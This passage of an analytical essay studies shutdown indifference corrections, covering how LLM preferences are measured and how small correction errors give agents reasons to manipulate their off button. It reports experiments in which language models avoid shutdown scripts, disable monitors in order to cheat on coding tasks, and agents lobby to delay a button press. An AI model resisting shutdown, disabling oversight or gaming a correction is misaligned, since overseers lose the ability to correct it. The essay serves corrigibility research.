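Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of ρ/(1 − ρ).

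| Choice frequency at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 69% |
| 75% | 63% | 90% |
| 88% | 73% | 98% |

The log-odds for the last row are 4.9 times those for the first at every temperature. Temperature therefore doesn't affect a correction measured against the gap between two reference outcomes, provided the researcher uses the logit model. With the normal model, the corresponding ratio would be 4.6 at T = 1 and 4.2 at T = 0.5.

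A utility gap measured in noise scales can't be interpreted without the temperature, because a gap of two noise scales at T = 1 becomes four at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the model always gives the answer with the highest score, so its choices reveal only a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between mean utilities at different temperatures. But doubling every utility at one temperature would leave these correlations unchanged, so they aren't evidence that the scale stayed the same.

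Temperature can determine whether a random utility model fits. Suppose that at T = 1 a language model chooses x over y 60% of the time, and chooses y over z and z over x equally often. A mixture of coherent rankings can produce these frequencies because they are below two-thirds, the limit for such a cycle. At T = 0.5 the frequencies rise to 69%, and no such mixture fits.

Noise also varies between models at the same temperature. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. For the seven open-weight models, they read the models' internal scores directly, which avoided sampling error. A quadratic utility function with one parameter for risk aversion accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in these models' log-odds. With the risk term held fixed, the estimates imply a noise scale at T = 1 of about 0.7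 percentage points of expected return for Gemma 4 31B and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B.

These formulas apply only to one-token answers. If a model reasons before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, so halving the temperature does not necessarily double the log-odds of the final choice.

### Order, wording and forced choice

Repeating a prompt measures only the randomness that remains when the prompt is fixed, but the scores themselves can change with the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models two identical portfolios, nine strongly favoured the portfolio in one of the two positions.

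When a model chooses option A regardless of which outcome is listed there, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o chose option A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, which improved predictions of unseen choices.

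Averaging the choice rates from the two orders can also hide a preference. Suppose x is better than y by one noise scale, and the model's bias towards option A is worth four noise scales. With logit noise, the model chooses x 99.3% of the time when x is option A and 4.7% of the time when x is option B. The average is 52%, which implies a gap of only 0.08 noise scales. Averaging the log-odds of choosing x, which are 5 and −3, recovers the gap of 1. Buchanan and Foster correct for position in this way, which works if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

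A language model's preference between two options can also depend on what else is on offer. In the logit model, adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was plainly worse than one already on offer, and the odds shifted in every language model they tested, although the models' rankings of portfolios were otherwise highly consistent. A designer who measured the gap between continuing and shutdown with only those two options available might therefore get a different answer when the agent has a third.

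Studies differ on how much wording affects a model's measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report high correlations between GPT-4o's utilities when they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or placed the question among software-engineering logs. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) finds larger effects in a survey of social and political opinions. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. The temperature was 0, so sampling noise cannot easily explain these shifts. The two studies' results may differ partly because they asked different questions. A list that includes both kayaks and asteroid impacts contains many large utility gaps, which keep a correlation high even if similar outcomes swap ranks.

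The 2025 paper *Randomness, Not Representation* also re-examines one of the best-known findings from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When the researchers included a neutral answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared. They averaged ratings instead of estimating exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure. The better format for a shutdown experiment is the one that more closely resembles the agent's situation, and an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone has something like a neutral answer available.

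### Rankings that appear only in averages

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations fell into seven categories, such as disloyalty and emotional harm. Each model judged six sets of examples in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices in total. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and used the probabilities of each answer's first token.

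In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking. The model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only eight sets, and only 13 of the 60 fitted a random utility model. GPT-5.2 did best, with majority choices that fitted a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets and met the 90% standard in six. Temperature affects the 90% standard but not the majority test. For example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises a choice frequency of 75% to 90%.

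Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five fitted both a single ranking and a random utility model. Gemini's average fitted a random utility model, although none of its 12 sets did.

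Averaging can create this kind of consistency because cycles in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 80% of the time each under one wording, and 20% of the time each under another. The average is an even split on every pair, which a mix of coherent rankings can produce. An agent deciding whether to interfere with its shutdown button sees one description at a time, so a correction based on the average could be wrong under both wordings.

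In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for inconsistency that remains when the wording and order are fixed. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Even within one wording and order, the models violated strong transitivity more than a single utility function with identically distributed noise would allow, although the labels on the options still varied at random.

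Some random utility models violate strong transitivity, although Chawla and colleagues say that all of them satisfy it. The Condorcet agent violates it, and the model in *Utility Engineering* can, because its noise differs between outcomes. Chawla and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against Fechnerian noise, but not against every model with one utility function.

As an alternative to a single logit model, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five, each with its own utilities and its own chance of answering at random. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as the single model, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of components ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

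These components may reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the third-largest of 50 cities in two components and as the 41st in the dominant one. It is also unclear when a model would "draw" a component. A model that answers in one token starts from essentially the same scores every time it gets exactly the same prompt, so there is no earlier draw for a designer to detect. A model that reasons first might settle on one ordering while reasoning and keep it for the rest of the conversation, but separate comparisons like these cannot show whether it does.

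### From stated choices to actions

A model's answers about hypothetical outcomes may not predict what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that those scenarios were hypothetical too. In their experiments, 20 models chose between tasks, including answering questions and doing professional work, and had to begin the one they chose. The researchers fitted a logit model with an extra term for position.

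More capable models produced fewer preference cycles on 900 pairs of questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding six models with a strong position bias weakened this to −0.60. The correlation on 720 pairs of professional tasks, after a similar exclusion, was −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues argue that a preference cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. The cause still matters for an indifference correction, because a designer can adjust for a stable position bias but not for an unstable ranking. The most capable models they tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones.

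*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. In the prompts, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could recognise better work.

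One explanation is that the fitted rankings describe how models answer questions about outcomes and have little influence on effort. The promised funding did have some effect, since the same study found that the models produced worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful. An indifference correction depends on whether the agent takes actions that change the chance of shutdown, and a ranking could guide those actions without affecting the quality of an essay.

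Other results suggest that preferences do influence some actions:

- In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.
- *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who will receive the money.
- *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated utilities from choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These utilities described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

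The last result is a reason to measure θ from decisions that resemble the ones the agent will face. Few researchers have checked whether utilities carry over to new settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies usually estimate preferences within one task, or elicit them without testing whether they explain behaviour in a strategically different environment.

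### Gambles and shutdown

The main studies sampled different things and made different assumptions about noise. None reports a utility for the model's own shutdown.

| Study | Choices sampled | Noise model | Evidence of fit | Gambles | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 outcomes, 23 models | Normal, with a variance for each outcome | Accuracy on unseen choices rises with capability | Yes | No, but includes deletion of model weights |
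| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Four subject areas, seven models | Normal, with a variance for each outcome | 94.4% of unseen choices | No | No |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios, 12 models | Logit | 89–98% of variation in open-weight models' log-odds | Only as averages and standard deviations | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions and professional tasks, 20 models | Logit, with a position term | Fewer cycles in more capable models | No | No |
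| Chawla and colleagues | Four tasks with 50 items each, seven models | Mixture of logit models | Usually predicts unseen pairs as well as one logit model or better | No | No |
| Wasson and colleagues | Seven kinds of moral violation, five models | Three tests that assume no particular noise distribution | 36 of 60 sets fit one ranking | No | No |

Mazeika and colleagues did test a related intervention, by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models increasingly disliked reversals of their stronger preferences. This result is relevant to Armstrong's version of the correction, which covers changes of goals, but a model's attitude to shutdown may differ from its attitude to such changes.

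Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck in which a model plays a game for points. Earning the maximum number brings a penalty, which in some versions is shutdown. To estimate θ from such a game, a researcher would have to vary the points at stake until the model accepted shutdown half the time, then use gambles to convert points into utility. The estimate would apply to real shutdown only if the model treated shutdown in the game as it would treat the real thing.

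## How much error an indifference correction can bear

Any estimate of θ will contain some error, and the error gives the agent a reason to change the chance of shutdown. Whether the agent acts on that reason depends on how much utility it would lose by interfering and how much interfering would change the chance of shutdown.

### The leftover incentive

As before, V is the value of continuing, S the value of shutdown and q the probability of a press. Suppose the agent receives a correction of V − S + e instead of the exact V − S, where e is the correction error. Its expected utility is then

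(1 − q)V + q(S + V − S + e) = V + qe.

If e is zero, q drops out. If e is positive, the agent benefits from causing shutdown, and if e is negative, it benefits from preventing it. When the agent can move q by δ in the direction it prefers, at a cost of c units of utility, it gains by doing so whenever

δ|e| > c.

The correction can therefore be wrong by up to c/δ before the agent gains from this form of interference. If V − S is 100 and the agent can raise the chance of a press from 5% to 95% by giving up 0.1 units of utility, the tolerance is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is roughly 0.1% of the correction.

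| Cost of interfering, c | Tolerance when δ = 0.1 | Tolerance when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with several ways to interfere can use whichever suits it best, so the smallest value of c/δ sets the limit.

Soares and colleagues prove two related theorems about the constant c_high in their simplest model, which gives the agent a reason to interfere if it is too low or too high. Let v be the agent's utility in the unpressed branch if it doesn't interfere, and let χ be the amount that interfering takes off v. Their proof implies that the agent will pay to lower the chance of a press by δ if

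c_high < v − χ − (1 − q)χ/δ.

The same calculation in the other direction shows that it will pay to raise the chance by δ if

c_high > v + (1 − q − δ)χ/δ.

These limits are not equally far from v. With q = 0.5, δ = 0.4 and χ = 0.1, c_high can be 0.225 too low but only 0.025 too high. This is because shutdown is worth c_high whatever the agent did first, so the agent loses χ only if the button stays unpressed. An agent that can make a press certain never loses χ, so any c_high above v gives it a reason to do so. The full correction avoids this asymmetry because it changes with the agent's first action, so the agent loses χ whether or not the button is pressed.

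Soares and colleagues remark that an approximate value may be good enough while manipulation is difficult, but it has to be more accurate as manipulation becomes easier.

### What counts as a cost

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, distinguishes two reasons an agent might leave its button alone. Interfering takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. The agent might also dislike interference for its own sake, if its designers have trained it to. Both reasons raise c and therefore the tolerance.

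Thornley doubts that designers can rely on either. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases also accept a loss now to change whether somebody presses the button later. "Button manipulation" is also a complicated concept, and designers can't yet check that an agent's trained dislike of it is strong enough and covers every form it might take.

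An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, suggests that an instruction can work like a large utility penalty for one model and a small one for another. Thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Developers have since released much stronger models. Confusion may explain part of the result, because researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

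### Lobbying in a simulated car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent that runs a car factory. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car earns 1 at any time. People press the button after six steps unless the agent influences them. The agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Since petrol cars earn more than electric ones before the press, it lobbies for a later one.

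Holtman tries to remove this incentive by changing the reward for electric cars built after the press. In these runs, each round of lobbying moves the press by 0.6 steps. Of the seven rewards Holtman tests, from 0.5 to 3.5, only 2.0 stops the lobbying. The agent still lobbies to delay the press when the reward is 1.5, and it lobbies for an earlier press when the reward is 2.5.

The inequality above implies that values very close to 2.0 should work too. For each round of lobbying, the agent gives up one petrol car, which is worth 2. If r is the new reward for an electric car, moving the press by 0.6 steps changes the agent's reward by 0.6 × 10 × |2 − r|. If we ignore discounting and the fact that the simulation runs in whole steps, lobbying is worthwhile only if r differs from 2 by more than a third. In other runs, Holtman gives the agent more influence, up to five steps per round, and r would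 then have to be within 0.04 of 2 to keep lobbying from being worthwhile.

Although the agent in this simulation knows exactly how its world works, rounding errors delayed the press by one step in a few runs of an earlier version. The delays may not have come from lobbying, but they are a reminder that a balance that is exact in theory may be inexact in software.

### Free or profitable interference

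If the agent loses nothing by interfering, the tolerance is zero and the sign of the error decides what the agent does. One of Thornley's theorems covers this case, because it concerns actions that change only the chance of a press. In the paper on trajectory lengths, Thornley calls exact indifference "a knife edge" and says designers will rarely achieve it.

The 2024 paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that discovers facts. The agent can have a short or a long trajectory, can discover between zero and five facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer. If its preferences are complete and transitive, each short trajectory can tie with at most one long one, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of short and long trajectories. Adding a fixed bonus to every short trajectory can change which pairs tie, but no more than six can tie at once.

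Armstrong's correction avoids this limit because it varies with the value of continuing, unlike a fixed bonus, so the agent's preference between two options can depend on what else was available. Thornley sees some promise in this but notes the faults that Soares and colleagues found. An error in the adjustment would still bring back the preference that the correction is meant to remove.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) finds a similar sensitivity in an agent that tries to learn what a human wants. In one example, there is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function. In half of those cases, the faulty agent takes an action that leaves the human 50 units worse off, whatever the human tells it. A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent can ignore it, and hard-coding the agent to obey the button doesn't help if the agent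 can avoid the one state in which the button works.

In a state where the human can shut the agent down, Carey then makes shutdown worth as much to the agent as it would expect to get by continuing from there. The agent enters that state if avoiding it would bring a trivial loss, and stays away if avoiding it would bring a trivial gain.

Holtman's factory agent behaves in the same way, even with a correction that leaves it no reason to lobby. It leaves the button alone when pressing or disabling it would reduce that step's car production by 1%, and presses or disables it when doing so would raise production by 1%. Holtman thinks designers can usually deter interference by building the button so that pressing or disabling it takes substantial resources. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts. Holtman's position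 is more convincing for the ways of interfering that designers have thought of, but less reassuring about the others, which a capable agent is more likely to find.

Carey also points out that if the agent is exactly indifferent, its preferences don't determine what it does. The designers could let a human break ties. But the agent would be indifferent whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown, so it would have to ask the human every time, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

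### Noisy agents

An agent with noisy choices doesn't always take the better option. In the earlier example, V − S is 100 and the agent can give up 0.1 utility to raise the chance of a press by 0.9. Interfering gains it 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if the correction error is 1, and loses it 0.1 if the correction is exact. The next table shows how often an agent with logit noise interferes.

| Noise scale, σ | Exact correction | Error of 0.1 | Error of 1 |
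|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 38% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 47.5% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 49.8% | 69% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 50.0% | 52% |

At σ = 10, an error of 1 makes little difference because the agent barely responds to a gain of 0.8. It also barely responds to a cost of 0.1, so it interferes about half the time even when the correction is exact. The correction still helps, since an uncorrected agent that could prevent a press on the same terms would do so 99.99% of the time.

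At σ = 0.02, the agent is almost always restrained if the correction is exact and almost never if the error is 1. An error of 0.1 is within the tolerance of 0.11, but the agent still interferes 38% of the time because the net loss from interfering is only half a noise scale. To keep the rate below 1%, the net loss must be at least 4.6 noise scales:

c − δ|e| ≥ 4.6σ.

With σ = 0.02, this allows an error of only 0.009. With σ = 10, even an exact correction would need a cost of 46, almost half the original difference between V and S.

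A low rate of interference may not be low enough if the agent has many opportunities. At 0.7% per opportunity, the agent has a 49% chance of interfering at least once in 100 independent opportunities, and disabling the button once may be enough. Repeated opportunities are also a problem if the variation comes from preferences that last for a while before changing, because the agent can then work steadily towards shutdown or against it in the meantime.

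### Letting the agent compute the correction

The agent can instead compute the correction itself when the button is pressed, an idea Holtman credits to Armstrong. In the factory, this stops the lobbying at every level of influence Holtman tests it with, including five steps per round.

Mistaken beliefs do not break the agent's indifference, because the correction comes from what Armstrong calls "the agent's own valuation". This assumes that the agent has only one valuation. Holtman's agent does, because it contains an explicit reward function and a perfect model of its world. A partially coherent agent may value continuing differently when it calculates a correction than when it decides what to do. For example, Ryan's agent with betweenness preferences would get a correction of 0.25 by averaging outcome utilities, but it needs 0.17. Raising the chance of shutdown from 5% to 95% would then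 improve its prospects by about 0.07 on a scale from the worst outcome to the best, so it would accept any smaller loss to do so.

Hudson has to address this issue when adapting the corrigibility transformation to neural networks. The network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their value. Hudson argues that it is reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs because both parts have the same information and processing. This is plausible, but shared processing doesn't guarantee that the actor uses all the information the critic uses. Hudson also warns that a critic trained to predict accurately may steer the actor towards actions that are easy to predict, and suggests setting two critics against each other to remove that incentive.

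### Tuning the correction until choices split evenly

Designers could instead find the correction by trial and error. They would offer the agent a choice between continuing and shutting down with a bonus, and adjust the bonus until the agent chose each option half the time. Like the standard gamble, this works for any symmetric noise. It requires no utility scale, only a bonus that the agent values and that the designers can vary finely.

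The number of choices this takes depends on the noise. With logit noise, n choices near the even split give the estimated correction a standard error of about 2σ/√n. At σ = 10, reducing the standard error to 0.11 (the tolerance in the example) takes about 32,400 choices. Even then, the error has nearly a one in three chance of exceeding the tolerance. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 124,000 choices.

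Tuning takes far fewer choices at σ = 0.02. After a short search for the point where the agent switches from continuing to shutdown, about 80 choices near that point would usually be enough to meet the 1% standard. A more consistent agent is therefore more sensitive to errors in its correction, but those errors are also easier to remove.

An even split can still be misleading, because strong, opposed preferences can produce one over a wide range of bonuses. An agent that recognises the procedure also has a reason to distort the result, since it can get a larger bonus by choosing continued operation more often than it otherwise would.

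Even a perfectly tuned bonus is right only for the situation the designers tuned it in. If the agent's prospects later improve, so that V exceeds S by 100.2 instead of 100, the old bonus is too small by 0.2 and preventing shutdown becomes worthwhile. Repeating 32,400 choices whenever the agent's prospects change is impractical, so the designers would need a rule that predicts the right bonus in situations they haven't tested.

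Cullen and colleagues tested how well a related kind of training carries over to an unfamiliar setting. In that setting, four language models trained to choose stochastically could pay to influence shutdown. They did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than after training with an ordinary reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when influencing shutdown offered only a small expected gain. The training therefore reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. A tuned bonus might carry over less well, because it depends on a number that changes with the situation, whereas these models only had to keep choosing stochastically.

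### Searching for the largest error

Suppose the designers have such a rule, and it supplies a correction for every plan the agent might follow. Write V(a), q(a) and e(a) for the value of continuing, the chance of shutdown and the correction error under plan a. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest

V(a) + q(a)e(a).

This favours plans that make shutdown likely and for which the correction overcompensates the agent. A small typical error does not prevent this if the agent considers many plans, because the agent can look for a plan with an unusually large error.

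The next table shows the average size of the largest overpayment when errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If errors are normally distributed, a single plan's error exceeds the tolerance of 0.11 in either direction less than 3% of the time. The last column uses a distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

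| Plans considered | Largest error, normal | Largest error, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 4 |

Considering a thousand times as many plans increases the largest error by half if errors are normally distributed, and tenfold if they are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. Maximising the measure weakens its link to the real goal only very slowly if the gap between them is normally distributed, but the two can become negatively correlated if the gap follows a power law.

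Thin tails are not enough if the errors depend on the plan. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which the options' true values are normally distributed, and the measurements contain random error only for options with true values between −1 and 1. The measurements are unbiased and the errors have thin tails. But the highest scores come almost entirely from options in that range with large positive errors, so the average true value of options scoring above a threshold does not keep rising as the threshold rises. It would rise without limit if the errors were independent of the true values.

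Errors in a shutdown correction probably depend on the plan, because designers will have more data about ordinary plans than strange ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which a decision-maker chooses the treatment with the highest estimated benefit. The estimates are accurate on average but wrong in a small region with little data, and the chosen treatment lies in that region. Its estimated benefit is comparable to that of the best available treatment, but its real benefit is zero.

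Holtman recommends that any powerful agent with an imperfect world model penalize actions whose outcomes it can't predict well, because otherwise it will seek out the errors in its model. The same kind of penalty could discourage plans for which the correction is uncertain. But the agent would need a good estimate of that uncertainty, which is hardest to get for the strangest plans.

A wider search can also turn up cheaper ways to interfere. The largest error then grows while the tolerance c/δ shrinks.

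### Replacing the balance with a margin

Some designs avoid the need for an exact balance by making the agent prefer to cooperate. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weight on deference is so large that no gain on the other four can make up for acting without permission.

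For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_control + 4ε_model).

The Δs are the margins by which the safety objectives outweigh the objectives below them. The other two terms measure how far the agent falls short of maximising its utility function and how far that function is from the intended one. If each margin is 1 and each error is 0.01, the bound is 15%. Larger margins or smaller errors reduce it. Exact indifference has a margin of zero, which makes a bound of this form useless.

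The guarantee has two limitations. Because ε_model is the largest error over all possible histories, a small average error isn't enough. The agent also waits for human approval whenever it can, much like the agent in Carey's example that lets a human break every tie.

Hudson's transformation uses a smaller margin, the fixed bonus for accepting an update. An error in the predicted value cancels out when the agent decides whether to accept, because the prediction is the same either way, but it does not cancel when the agent compares courses of action. In Hudson's grid environment, the agent can go straight to a target or first detour to disable shutdown signals. It will take the detour if it overestimates the detour's value by more than the direct route's actual advantage. Hudson therefore says that disrupting updates must always leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

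In the first grid experiment, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended, whereas agents that received a small or large extra reward for accepting updates almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it detected the intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% after a prompt told them to pursue the transformed goal instead.

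*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) does without the correction. The agent learns about the real world but chooses its actions using an edited model, in which the events that should not influence it do not affect its reward. Designers therefore have no θ to estimate, but they must decide what to edit, and the edits can make the agent less useful. Deleting every source of reward from the model would make the agent indifferent to everything, including its task.
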